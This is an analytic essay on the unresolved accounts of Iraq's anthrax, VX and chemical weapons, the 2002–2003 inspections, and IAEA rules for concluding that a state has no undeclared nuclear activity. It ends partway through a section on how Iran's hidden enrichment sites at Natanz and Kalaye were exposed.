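Inspectors could settle little once the weapons and records were gone, as the dispute over anthrax shows. Iraq declared that it had made 8,445 liters of liquid anthrax, 20 liters at a laboratory in 1989 and the rest at Al Hakam in 1990. It said it had filled 50 bombs and five missile warheads, leaving about 3,400 liters in storage, and had destroyed both the weapons and the stored anthrax in July and August 1991.

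An annual report from Al Hakam supported the figure for 1990, and UNSCOM considered the report credible. But Iraq might have made more at another plant or in another year. UNSCOM had no production records to check, so it estimated how much Iraq could have made. It calculated 22,000 to 39,000 liters from the fermenters, and 15,000 to 25,000 liters from the growth medium (the nutrients that bacteria feed on) that Iraq could not account for. Both are estimates of capacity, so Iraq may have made only 8,445 liters.

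UNMOVIC had information, from a source it did not name, that Iraq had held 7,000 liters more biological agent during the 1991 Gulf War than it declared, and it thought this was probably all anthrax. Inspectors had found traces of anthrax on equipment at a vaccine plant where Iraq said it had never made any. A senior scientist there said the fermenters had been running in early January 1991, after the date Iraq gave for the end of production. Those fermenters and the ones at Al Hakam could together have made about 7,000 liters in two weeks. That much anthrax would have used 140 kg of yeast extract, and Iraq said 167 kg had been lost or stolen.

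Iraq also had a use for more anthrax, because it was converting aircraft fuel tanks to spray it, and the 12 planned tanks would have needed over 24,000 liters. The 7,000 undeclared liters and the 3,400 that Iraq said it had in storage add up to about 10,000 liters, which is also UNMOVIC's estimate of how much anthrax Iraq had moved to sites away from Al Hakam during the war.

Physical evidence could not confirm Iraq's account of the biological weapons it had destroyed. Samples from the place where Iraq said it had dumped the anthrax contained live spores, but inspectors could not tell from them how much Iraq had poured out there, or when. At the range where Iraq said it had blown up its biological bombs, UNSCOM found three intact bombs and fragments of about 20 more in 1997, then stopped because of the danger from unexploded ammunition. Iraq resumed digging in February 2003 and by 3 March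 had recovered eight complete bombs and 94 base plates. Counting only those filled with anthrax or botulinum toxin, it had declared 150 bombs. Even a full set of base plates would not have proved that Iraq had destroyed all its biological bombs, because the chemical version had the same plate. Tests on fragments of missile warheads suggested that at least seven had held anthrax, although Iraq had declared five.

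UNMOVIC also found Iraq's account implausible. Iraq had ordered its weapons plants to move all dangerous materials out before the war, so it was unlikely to have left the anthrax at Al Hakam. It was even less likely to have brought the anthrax back in July 1991, when inspectors might arrive any day and staff were busy scrubbing the plant. UNMOVIC concluded that the destruction at Al Hakam had probably never happened, and that there was a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 liters of anthrax had survived 1991 and might still exist.

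The evidence gave much better reason to conclude that Iraq was lying about Al Hakam than to presume that the anthrax still existed. Iraq could have destroyed the anthrax somewhere else and lied about the place, and it seems to have done so. Rihab Taha, the scientist who had run Al Hakam, told interrogators while in American custody after the invasion that her staff had taken anthrax from the plant in April 1991 and stored it in a bungalow near Saddam's palace at Radwaniyah, west of Baghdad (The Washington Times, 2005). She said that later that year they treated it with chemicals to kill it and dumped it nearby, on ground surrounded by Special Republican Guard barracks.

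The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq for banned weapons after the invasion, reported that the Iraqis who dumped anthrax within sight of a presidential palace had not told the inspectors. The main reason they gave was fear that their own government would find out. This account rests on testimony, some of it from prisoners, and nobody measured how much was dumped. But it explains why Iraq gave a false account of Al Hakam even though it had no stockpile to protect.

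### Chemical bombs, VX and old shells

In UNMOVIC's list of March 2003 the unresolved items differed a great deal in how dangerous any leftovers could still have been:

| Weapon | What Iraq said | What inspectors could not confirm | Could leftovers still work in 2003? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 8,445 liters made, none left after 1991 | The fate of about 10,000 liters | Yes, if stored properly |
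| Botulinum toxin | About 19,000 liters made, none left after 1991 | The total, which could have been at least double | Probably not |
| VX nerve agent | 1.5 tonnes made in 1990, which spoiled | The amount dumped and the fate of the ingredients | Not if made by Iraq's quick method; purer, stabilized VX could |
| Mustard gas shells | About 550 missing because of rough bookkeeping | Where the shells had gone | Yes, for decades |
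| Chemical aerial bombs | Used up in the war with Iran | The fate of 6,526 bombs | Possibly, depending on the contents |

The figure of 6,526 bombs came from comparing two Iraqi documents. In 1998 an inspector found an air force record of the chemical bombs used in the war with Iran, but Iraqi officials took it from her, and Iraq gave it to the UN only in late 2002. It showed 6,526 fewer bombs used than Iraq had declared. Blix told the Security Council that these would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq answered that an officer had compiled the record in 1995 without data from three air bases, whose files had been lost when the bases were occupied in 1991. No one had seen any of the missing bombs, and the gap would have been the same whether Iraq had hidden them or the officer had left out three bases.

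The loss of Iraq's VX records was itself suspicious. Iraq said it had destroyed all its papers on VX work in 1990, and supported this with handwritten notes of spoken orders to destroy any evidence of VX. Laboratory tests were also inconclusive. Tests on warhead fragments in 1998 found traces of broken-down VX and a chemical used to stabilize it. In a second set of tests, one laboratory found a substance that might have come from nerve agent or from something more ordinary, and two found nothing. In February 2003 Iraq offered to measure how much VX it had poured into the ground. UNMOVIC doubted that the measurement would be accurate enough, and replied that the main question was whether the VX had been pure and stable enough to store.

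### The last inspections

In November 2002 the Security Council passed Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and 30 days to submit a new declaration. Inspectors returned on 27 November, and UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) describes a rush to get people and equipment in place. On 7 December Iraq delivered a declaration of about 12,000 pages that largely repeated earlier ones. On 19 December Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, his successor as head of the IAEA, called it inadequate. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), they stated in each of their four reports between January and March 2003 that Iraq cooperated well on access but offered little evidence that it had disarmed.

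By 7 March the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites, in addition to the hundreds by Blix's teams. Blix's inspectors found no banned chemical or biological work from the years without inspections, and no underground facility of interest. They did find fewer than 20 old chemical warheads. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, Blix told the Security Council in January that the first of these might be "the tip of a submerged iceberg". Iraq had also tested its new Al Samoud 2 missile to 183 km, beyond the 150 km limit. It began destroying the missiles under supervision on 1 March and destroyed nine more on 5 March, according to UN News' *UN to release list of remaining tasks for complete Iraqi disarmament* (2003).

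Some intelligence reports gave inspectors no specific place to search. Several governments described small biological factories mounted on trucks. UNMOVIC had no access to the people behind these reports, and Iraq had many thousands of trucks. The main source, an Iraqi defector in Germany, admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

The nuclear inspectors could check Iraq's procurement records. The United States said that aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for uranium centrifuges. Kelley says the trading company involved opened all of its files to the IAEA. The specifications matched the casing of an Italian rocket used by NATO countries, and the tubes were cheap. In the last weeks before the war, an IAEA team went from one trading house to the next, copying entire hard drives. The team made two copies of each drive, left one with the Iraqis under seal, and computed a digital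 fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single bit, so either side could prove tampering by the other. The team found no nuclear purchases, and the suspicious magnets in press reports were for loudspeakers. UNMOVIC's missile, chemical and biological sections had declined to take part.

On 7 March ElBaradei told the Security Council that after three months his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. He also said that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. Blix said that Iraq had become more active since the end of January and that his remaining work would take months (Acronym Institute, *Weapons Inspectors' Briefing on Iraq, UN Security Council, March 7*).

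Hans Blix's staff had just sorted about 100 unresolved issues into 29 groups and suggested what Iraq could do about each. The list was meant to keep governments from demanding new evidence each time Iraq met a demand. But many of the suggestions were that Iraq hand over any remaining stocks or give credible evidence that it had none, and Iraq had destroyed much of the evidence that might have persuaded anyone by the end of 1991.

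On the same day, the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a resolution with a deadline of 17 March. The draft, as quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, required Iraq to be "yielding possession" of all its banned weapons and all information on past destruction. A state without weapons could hand over only the information. The Security Council never voted on the draft. Its members seemed to agree that Iraq had not fully cooperated, but they disagreed over whether to go to war or continue inspections.

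### From a gap to a stockpile

On 27 January 2003 Blix contrasted Iraq with South Africa, telling the Security Council that South Africa had itself decided to give up its nuclear weapons and had welcomed inspection, whereas Iraq still seemed not to have genuinely accepted disarmament. That month the White House published *What Does Disarmament Look Like?*, which cited South Africa, Ukraine and Kazakhstan as countries that had disarmed openly.

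The comparison with South Africa was fair about attitude, but South Africa had also disarmed in secret and destroyed most of its design papers. It could still account for its bombs because it had kept the uranium, whereas a country that pours its anthrax into the ground leaves inspectors nothing to weigh. *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm*, a comparison of nuclear inspections in Iraq, South Africa, Libya and North Korea, finds that the decisive factor was whether the state wanted to show compliance, and that techniques never held inspectors back. That is a reasonable reading of the nuclear cases, but for anthrax and VX, Iraq's willingness in 2003 could not restore the evidence it had destroyed in 1991.

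Officials then treated the missing evidence as if it showed that weapons were missing. UNSCOM had estimated that Iraq could have made up to 25,000 liters of anthrax from its unexplained growth medium. In his speech to the Security Council on 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell cited that upper estimate and said that Iraq had not accounted for even a teaspoonful. Fox News (2015) reports that he said of the discrepancy, "This is evidence, not conjecture". The discrepancy was evidence that Iraq's accounts did not balance, but to infer a stockpile from it, one had to assume that Iraq had produced at full capacity, that it had destroyed nothing it couldn't prove it had destroyed, and that what was left had kept for twelve years. BASIC (2018), a security think tank, notes that the British and American governments made sweeping claims about "unaccounted for" stockpiles of biological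 weapons.

Blix had warned against this step on 14 February, when he said of the 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", though he did not rule it out. Three weeks later, his working paper came closer to concluding that Iraq still had anthrax.

The liters and tonnes that Iraq could not account for were weak evidence that it still had banned weapons. Suppose an observer thought there was a 50% chance that it did. An Iraq with hidden weapons would certainly have had gaps in its accounts, but an Iraq that had destroyed everything in secret and burned the records would have had them too, say with a probability of 95%. By Bayes' rule, seeing the gaps should then have moved the observer from 50% to about 51%. Iraq's history of lying was a much better reason for suspicion.

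### What the searchers found after the invasion

The Iraq Survey Group, led by former UNSCOM deputy head Charles Duelfer, published its main report in October 2004. The group concluded that Iraq's banned weapons capability was "essentially destroyed in 1991" and that Saddam wanted to rebuild it once sanctions ended and the economy recovered, focusing on missiles and battlefield chemical weapons. It found no conclusive evidence that Iraq had kept or acquired smallpox. It was troubled by Iraqi research on making growth medium at home, which would have helped a future biological program get around sanctions, but it found no direct evidence that anyone had used the medium to grow anthrax after 1991.

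Iraq's declarations were nevertheless incomplete. The New York Times reported in 2014 that American and Iraqi troops had found about 5,000 old chemical warheads, shells and bombs between 2004 and 2011. The weapons dated from before 1991, and many were corroded or leaking, but some could still injure the soldiers who handled them. Iraq had lost track of part of its arsenal, so it could not have produced a complete list in 2003 even if it had been entirely honest.

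### Why would a country without weapons look guilty?

One popular explanation for Iraq's failure to prove its disarmament is that Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to think he might still have weapons of mass destruction. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iran was the main reason he valued such weapons. He told his FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had been more worried about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about American punishment for keeping inspectors out. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), by Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, models this reasoning with a small country facing a stronger rival. If the small country refuses inspections, the rival cannot tell whether it is armed. This doubt partly deters the rival, so the small country has less need to pay for real weapons.

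Iraq had two enemies, which made bluffing harder. Suppose Iran would attack only if it put the chance that Iraq had banned weapons below 20%, and the United States only if it put the chance above 60%. Any shared estimate between those figures would keep both from attacking. If the American threshold then fell to 10%, no estimate would be safe, because one low enough to prevent an American attack would leave Iraq open to an Iranian one. The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 probably lowered the American threshold in this way. Duelfer wrote in the Iraq Survey Group's report that without the attacks Saddam might well still have been in power.

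The theory that Saddam was deliberately ambiguous about his weapons to mislead Iran fits 1998 to 2002, when Iraq kept inspectors out, better than it fits the months before the war. In those months Iraq was loudly denying that it had weapons of mass destruction, opening its company files and crushing its missiles. Kelley rejects the theory altogether and says some people promoted it to cast doubt on the inspectors. One piece of evidence for it comes from Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, who said that Saddam surprised his own generals before the war by telling them Iraq had no such weapons. If the generals had believed the weapons existed, Iran might have believed it too, but Saddam's secrecy with his army doesn't prove that he meant to mislead Iran.

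Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), using Iraqi records and interviews, that there was no such plan. A government that has cheated and stopped must decide how much to confess. A full confession proves that it lied before and may bring more punishment, while a partial one leaves it under suspicion. Iraqi leaders disagreed about which was worse and struggled to make their subordinates carry out either policy. Admitting to the 181 pieces of glass equipment, for example, made UNSCOM trust Iraq less.

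Iraqi officials also had reason to think that a full confession would hurt them and bring no benefit. Resolution 687 tied the oil embargo to disarmament, but in March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that the United States did not agree with lifting sanctions just because Iraq had met its weapons obligations. Kelley recalls that the United States steadily pressed the Action Team, as late as 2003, to say publicly that there were "unsettled issues", which were minor and unlikely ever to be settled. These doubts don't explain why Iraq began by lying in 1991, before it had tested what honesty would bring.

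Gregory Koblentz stresses the regime's fear for its own survival. The organizations that hid Iraq's weapons also guarded Saddam, so inspectors who pursued the weapons kept encountering his bodyguards. Iraq was right to suspect spying. By Kelley's account, UNSCOM let some of its missile inspectors plant sensing devices unrelated to their mandate, which ruined UNSCOM's reputation and led to its replacement by UNMOVIC. Iraqi officials also feared Saddam. Taha's staff hid where they had dumped the anthrax because the site was next to a palace. The Iraq Survey Group was unsure how far up the hierarchy the truth was known, so the ministers who repeated the false story to inspectors may have believed it.

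The anthrax case is hard to reconcile with a bluff aimed at Iran, because Iraq insisted that the anthrax was gone and lied only about where and when it had dumped it. The lie fits the explanation of fear inside the regime very well, and the cheater's dilemma fairly well.

Kelley's own, simpler explanation is that Iraq cooperated fully in 2002 and 2003 and Washington had already decided on war. He has strong evidence of cooperation from the nuclear inspections, but Iraq cooperated less consistently in other areas. It named fewer than 132 specialists from its entire chemical weapons program, while UNMOVIC knew of over 325 people in research or production posts at one plant. Iraq did not properly identify the foreign suppliers of almost 500 missile-related imports, possibly to protect companies that were breaking the sanctions. Inspectors also found a drone with a wingspan of 7.45 meters that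 Iraq had not declared. In February 2003 Iraq was still offering to have the supposed anthrax dump at Al Hakam examined with advanced technology.

The nuclear record supports his view of Washington. Iraq had its best evidence on the nuclear issue, the inspectors had the fewest open questions there, and the specific American claims had failed when the IAEA checked them. On 16 March, nine days after ElBaradei's report and four days before the invasion began, Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that he thought ElBaradei was wrong.

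## The rules for concluding that a country has no undeclared nuclear activity

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA from 1972, and before the 1991 Gulf War inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research center about twice a year. They checked the reactor fuel Iraq had declared there and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were trying to enrich uranium for a bomb in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at plants such as Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. The inspectors did not enter those buildings because Iraq had not declared any nuclear material in them.

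Under the location-by-location practice that Hooper described, inspectors looked for signs that operators were secretly making plutonium in declared reactors, but did not look for undeclared material elsewhere in the country.

### How completeness became the IAEA's job

In July 1991 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the 35 member states that oversee the agency, condemned Iraq for failing to declare nuclear material. Two months later the agency was instructed to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete. In December Hans Blix told the Board that inspectors could not "roam the entire territory of the State in a blind search". They needed information about where to look, and he wanted to use press reports and intelligence from member states as well as official declarations. He admitted that some governments might supply information for their own ends, but thought refusing all of it would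 be a worse mistake.

In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to ensure that all nuclear material in such states was under safeguards. A year later it demanded a complete account from North Korea. In 1995, during the reform program that Hooper managed, the Board agreed that inspectors should verify "the correctness and completeness of States' declarations".

### The argument over the legal text

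Every comprehensive safeguards agreement follows a model text that IAEA member states negotiated in the early 1970s. The text gives the agency the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material "in all peaceful nuclear activities" in the state. Iran has argued in replies to IAEA reports that this does not cover searching for undeclared material, which it says the agency can do only under the voluntary Additional Protocol. Daniel Joyner, an American professor of international law, has also argued that a safeguards agreement alone gives the agency much narrower authority than the agency claims.

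One argument for the narrow reading is that the stated purpose of safeguards is to verify that material "is not diverted" to weapons, and material that was never in the accounts cannot be diverted from them. Another is that a secret bomb program is not a "peaceful" activity, so its uranium would literally fall outside the text.

The drafting history is strong evidence against this reading. During the negotiations one state proposed that inspectors should check only material a state had reported, but the others rejected this. The negotiators included the word "peaceful" because the NPT allows some military uses of nuclear material, such as submarine reactors, and a state must make arrangements with the agency before it withdraws material for them. If the word excluded everything military, a state could keep inspectors away from a bomb program by calling it military.

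Critics also question how much the Board's decisions of the 1990s prove, because some concerned particular countries and others were chairman's summaries that no one voted on. In treaty law, later practice can settle the meaning of a text only if it shows that the parties agree on that meaning. The parties to Iran's agreement are Iran and the IAEA, so a decision about South Africa is weak evidence that Iran agreed. Defenders reply that the agreements are identical in substance, and that the Board has used chairman's summaries for matters as serious as Romania's non-compliance in 1992.

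The critics' best point is that the IAEA itself declines to say that a state without an Additional Protocol has no undeclared material. They argue that it would not need the Protocol if the agreement already gave it the power to find out. The agency answers that it can have a duty without having the means to carry it out, just as a tax office can have a duty to find undeclared income without the right to see everyone's bank records.

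The agency has the stronger case that it should verify completeness, mainly because the states that wrote the model agreement considered a narrower rule and rejected it. Its critics are more convincing about the limits of its powers, since the agreement gives inspectors few rights outside declared facilities.

### Special inspections

The strongest of those rights is the special inspection. If the IAEA considers the information from a state inadequate, it can ask to visit places the state has not declared. The visit requires the state's agreement. If the state refuses, the Board can declare the access "essential and urgent" and report the state to the UN Security Council.

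The agency carried out a special inspection in Romania in 1992 at the request of the Romanian government, which had disclosed that the previous regime separated a small amount of plutonium in 1985. North Korea is the only state where the agency has sought one against the government's will. In February 1993 Blix asked to visit two sites there that inspectors had identified with the help of satellite images. The agency wanted to sample the waste to work out whether North Korea had separated more plutonium than it declared. Blix did not claim that plutonium was hidden at the sites. North Korea refused, the Board backed Blix, and in March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported it to the Security Council on 1 April, but inspectors never got their samples.

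Later directors general have had little reason to try again, because requesting a special inspection means publicly accusing a state. If the state refuses, the agency can only refer the matter to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a response. Syria is the clearest case of the agency holding back. Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in 2007, and the IAEA concluded that it was very likely a reactor Syria should have declared. The agency did not request a special inspection, and in 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance on the evidence it already had. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), Syria had still not answered questions about the site. The agency nonetheless concluded that Syria's declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities that year. That finding covered only what Syria had declared, so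 it did not rule out an undeclared reactor.

### What the Additional Protocol adds

The Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that brings an additional protocol into force accepts wider duties in advance, so inspectors can visit undeclared places without first alleging that something is wrong.

| | Safeguards agreement alone | With an Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
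| What the state reports | Nuclear material and the facilities that handle it | Also uranium mines, every building on a nuclear site, fuel research that uses no nuclear material, workshops that make parts such as centrifuge rotors, exports of nuclear equipment, and ten-year plans |
| Where inspectors can go | Mainly agreed points at declared facilities | Also any place on a nuclear site, the other places the state reports, and elsewhere to take environmental samples |
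| Usual notice | 24 hours or a week, depending on the material | 24 hours, or 2 hours for another building on a site they are already inspecting |
| Strongest yearly finding | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |

Analysts can compare the wider reports with the uranium accounts. If a workshop has made 3,000 centrifuge rotors and the state's declared plants contain 1,000 centrifuges, inspectors can ask where the other 2,000 rotors went. The reports can also reveal past lapses. In 2004, after its Protocol took effect, South Korea disclosed that some of its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000.

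Environmental sampling works because uranium dust is hard to clean up completely. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory picks out single particles and measures what share of the uranium in each is U-235. A particle of uranium enriched to 90% needs an explanation if it turns up in a building that supposedly handled only reactor fuel. Inspectors can take these samples at declared facilities under an ordinary agreement. Under the Protocol, they can also take them at other places they choose, and a state that cannot let them in must try to satisfy them at a neighboring location or by other means.

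States kept some limits on inspectors. A government can cover equipment to protect military or commercial secrets, which partly addresses the concern that inspectors will see more than they need to. Inspectors are not allowed to check the wider reports "mechanistically or systematically", so they have to choose which ones to pursue. They also cannot sample the air or water across a whole region to look for an unknown plant unless the Board first approves the method.

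### How the IAEA decides

Each year, the agency's staff, known as the Secretariat, decide which states receive the broader conclusion, a finding that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Only states with both an agreement and a Protocol in force are eligible. The Board takes note of the Secretariat's report, but governments do not vote on which countries receive the finding.

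Analysts first gather everything the agency knows about a state, including its accounts, its reports under the Protocol, inspection results, satellite images and outside information, and check whether these fit together as one nuclear program. Inspectors make further visits where the analysts have doubts, and the staff must address every anomaly and inconsistency. The Secretariat draws the conclusion only if it then sees no sign that the state might be pursuing weapons. It reports that it found "no indication of the diversion of declared nuclear material" and "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities".

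Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reported figures for 2025 that the agency presented at the symposium in November 2026. Inspectors made nearly 3,000 checks in 191 states and collected nearly 1,000 samples, and analysts bought more than 2,800 satellite images. That is about five samples per state, so the agency cannot be searching countries at random.

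According to an EU statement to the Board (2026), 75 states received the broader conclusion for 2025 and another 63 with a Protocol were still waiting for it. Those 63 received the weaker finding that their declared material remained in peaceful activities. Iran stopped applying its Protocol in 2021, and the agency can no longer rule out that Iran's declared material has been diverted, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

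The IAEA now draws no conclusion for states that still have an old simplified arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material. There were 15 such states in 2024. Under this arrangement, a government does not have to submit an initial report, and the IAEA cannot use special inspections.

A state without the broader conclusion is not necessarily under suspicion. For 2019, the states still waiting for it included Costa Rica and Fiji as well as Iran.

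### When the finding is withdrawn

Ukraine had the broader conclusion for 2019 and no longer has it. The EU told the Board in June 2026 that the IAEA was "again" unable to draw the conclusion, because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some material that Ukraine had declared earlier. Inspectors had found no sign of a hidden program, but they could no longer check part of the evidence, and under the rules that was enough to withhold the conclusion. Libya seems to have lost it too. The IAEA disclosed that one state, unnamed in its summary, had dropped off the list for 2019, and Tariq Rauf, a former agency official, identified it as Libya in notes on a copy of the report.

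Withdrawing the broader conclusion has practical effects, because the agency can inspect a state's declared facilities less often while the conclusion stands. The agency reasons that a state with no hidden plant has little use for diverted fuel. This saves effort, but if the agency has missed a hidden plant, it will also be checking the declared ones less closely.

### South Africa from 2002 to 2010

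South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, but its Additional Protocol took effect in 2002, and the IAEA first drew the broader conclusion for 2010. The delay until 2002 was procedural, because the IAEA could not draw the conclusion until a Protocol was in force, and no country had one before 1997. South Africa's standing invitation to inspectors was in some ways more generous than the Protocol, but it did not meet this requirement.

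The other eight years are harder to explain, because the agency keeps its evaluations of individual countries confidential. The most likely cause is the old program, with its imperfect uranium measurements and drums of contaminated waste. Eight years was not an unusual wait, however. Japan received the finding in 2004, less than five years after its Protocol took effect, but Morocco, whose Protocol dates from 2011, first received it for 2024. Morocco has never had a weapons program, so a long wait is weak evidence that a country is hiding something.

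The agency did not wait for perfect accounts either. By Kelley's dates, it drew the first broader conclusion before anyone had characterized some of the HEU waste. The Secretariat must have judged that the remaining unknowns about the waste drums were no cause for concern.

South African diplomats cited the delay as a reason for patience. When the Board discussed evidence that Iran had worked on nuclear weapons, South Africa's representative, Minty (2011), reminded it in *Statement by Ambassador Abdul Samad Minty* that the agency had needed "nearly 18 years" to reach its conclusion about South Africa, apparently counting from the 1993 disclosure. He took this as proof of how thorough and slow inspection is, and warned against racing "to premature conclusions" about Iran. He was also uneasy that some of the main allegations came from only one or two governments, and thought the Board should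 aim to correct rather than punish.

His comparison is only partly valid. South Africa had already admitted its program and closed its pilot enrichment plant, and its HEU was under IAEA seals during the long inquiry. Other governments had accepted the 1993 findings long before 2010, so the wait did South Africa little harm and put nobody at risk. If a state denies having a weapons program and keeps enriching uranium, a long inquiry may give it time to build a bomb.

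### What "no indication" asserts

The IAEA's conclusion describes what the agency has seen. It is more than a lack of evidence, because staff have to look for signs of hidden work and explain any inconsistencies. The agency used the same reasoning in early 2003, when it correctly concluded from a thorough search that found nothing that there was no sign of a revived nuclear program in Iraq.

A conclusion under these rules does not cover what a country did in the past. The finding for 2010 concerned the nuclear material South Africa had that year, and would have been just as true if South Africa had helped Israel with a test in 1979. Inspectors also cannot learn much about work that uses no nuclear material, such as designing a bomb, by checking uranium and taking samples.

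The finding also has the same wording for all 75 states, and the agency does not publish how likely it would have been to find a hidden program in each. Suppose it had a 50% chance of finding a program in any country that was hiding one. The finding would then lower an observer's estimate of the chance that a country is hiding a program from 1% to 0.5%, or from 20% to 11%.

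## How Iran's hidden sites at Natanz and Fordow were exposed

No detection rate for hidden nuclear programs has been published, so people tend to judge the chance of finding one from the programs that have come to light. Two of the best-known examples are in Iran, which has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1974. Between 2002 and 2009, outsiders revealed that Iran was building two undeclared enrichment plants, one near the town of Natanz and one at Fordow, near the city of Qom.

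### Who found Natanz

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told a press conference in Washington that Iran was building "top secret" nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak behind front companies. The arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis disputes the many accounts that credit the group with the discovery. His *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006) relies mainly on a December 2002 article by the journalist Mark Hibbs. Hibbs reported that American analysts had suspected a secret enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year, based on reconnaissance photographs and information about Iran's purchases. In mid-2002 the United States gave the IAEA the coordinates, and a few staff in Vienna began studying commercial satellite pictures. Gerami and Goldschmidt, in *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance,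 2002–2006* (2012), date the American briefing to nearly three months before the press conference. They add that several governments had been telling the agency about possible undeclared work in Iran since the early 1990s.

The exiles also wrongly described the plant as a site for producing nuclear fuel. Lewis thinks somebody leaked the American findings to them, and the Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* reports a widespread belief that their information came from Israeli intelligence, but neither account has public proof.

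The Americans may have had a source among Iran's suppliers. Lewis cites the journalist Ron Suskind, who wrote that American intelligence had recruited Urs Tinner in the 1990s. Tinner belonged to the smuggling network of the Pakistani weapons scientist A. Q. Khan, and the Americans left him in place to identify its customers.

In December 2002 ISIS released satellite photographs of Natanz. Its analyst Corey Hinderstein told CNN that the site was probably a centrifuge plant, where fast-spinning cylinders separate U-235 from the rest of the uranium. *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* (Lewis, 2007) credits her as the first person to say so publicly. A State Department spokesman, quoted by the Acronym Institute, said Iran "clearly intended to harden and bury that facility". The photographs were so useful because they were taken after Iran had dug two enormous pits and before it covered them.

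Iran replied that it had fully informed the IAEA, but the agency's record contradicts this. In September 2002 ElBaradei asked Iran's vice president whether the press reports were true, and they agreed on a visit. Iran first scheduled it for October but did not allow it until 21 and 22 February 2003. During this visit Iran declared the plants for the first time, according to the IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). They were a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges, with over 100 casings already in place, and a commercial plant for more than 50,000 centrifuges. The work was more advanced than the agency had realized.

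### The uranium at Kalaye Electric

Iran could legally build centrifuges without telling the IAEA, but it had to report putting uranium in them. Iranian officials therefore insisted that their centrifuge work, which they dated to 1997, had relied on published information, computer simulations and tests without nuclear material.

After repeated requests from the IAEA, a supplier state confirmed that it had shipped 1,800 kg of uranium compounds to Iran in 1991, including a tonne of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. Iran had never reported the shipment. It argued that it did not have to, because the amount was below one "effective kilogram", a unit equal to 10 tonnes of natural uranium. The IAEA replied that this threshold applied only to advance notice of imports. Inspectors also found that 1.9 kg of the gas was missing from the cylinders, which Iran blamed on leaking valves.

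In February 2003 the IAEA asked to take samples at the Kalaye Electric Company, a Tehran workshop that Iran admitted using to make centrifuge parts. Iran refused, saying that only an Additional Protocol would oblige it to agree. It let inspectors into part of the workshop in March and all of it in May, but did not allow samples until August. By then workers had considerably modified the premises, according to the agency's August report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). Iran said it was turning a storage building into a laboratory. The New Paradigms Forum recounts that the samples still contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. In October 2003 Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with some of the gas it had imported in 1991.

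Inspectors sometimes missed undeclared work even when a tip led them to the right site. That August they visited a laser laboratory at Lashkar Ab'ad because of public reports about enrichment there, and saw no sign of it. Iran had already moved some of the equipment out. In October it admitted that scientists had used lasers to enrich uranium there.

### Tracing the particles to imported parts

Inspectors had also swabbed the pilot plant at Natanz before Iran put any uranium into it. They expected to find no enriched uranium, a baseline that would make later changes easier to spot. On 11 June 2003 the IAEA gave Iran the results, which showed particles of highly enriched uranium.

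The particles could have come from a secret enrichment plant, but Iran said they had arrived on centrifuge parts it had bought abroad. The mix of isotopes in a particle depends on how and where the uranium was enriched. If Iran was right, the contamination should cluster on imported parts and match the dust at the place they came from. The inspectors found two types of highly enriched uranium (HEU), and the surfaces of different centrifuge casings gave different results. They asked how Iran had obtained each casing, then sampled components that Iran said it had imported and others it said it had made.

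The agency also needed samples from the supplier, so another government had to cooperate. The Mail & Guardian's *SA 'regrets' lack of conclusion on Iran* (2006) reports that the question was still open in March 2006 and that inspectors were waiting for information from another member state. By then Pakistan had sent the agency some old centrifuge parts, and tests on them had supported Iran's explanation for most of the HEU.

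The IAEA had used the same kind of comparison for depleted uranium found at two sites in Tehran. Iran suggested that the particles came from shielded containers it had received from abroad. The agency compared them with samples taken in the countries that had sent the containers, and concluded that this was possible. Iran gave a different explanation for depleted uranium in a sample from another Tehran laboratory. It said that "intensive investigations" had shown that scientists made a uranium compound there around 1990, using material imported in 1977.

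Iran's explanation for the HEU was therefore mostly true, but that explanation undermined its claim to have developed the centrifuges itself. IAEA experts had recognized an early European design, and judged that nobody could have reached the level of development seen at Natanz without testing the machines with uranium gas. In August 2003 Iranian officials changed their account, saying they had decided on the program in 1985 and received centrifuge drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987.

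### Fordow: watched for years, then declared

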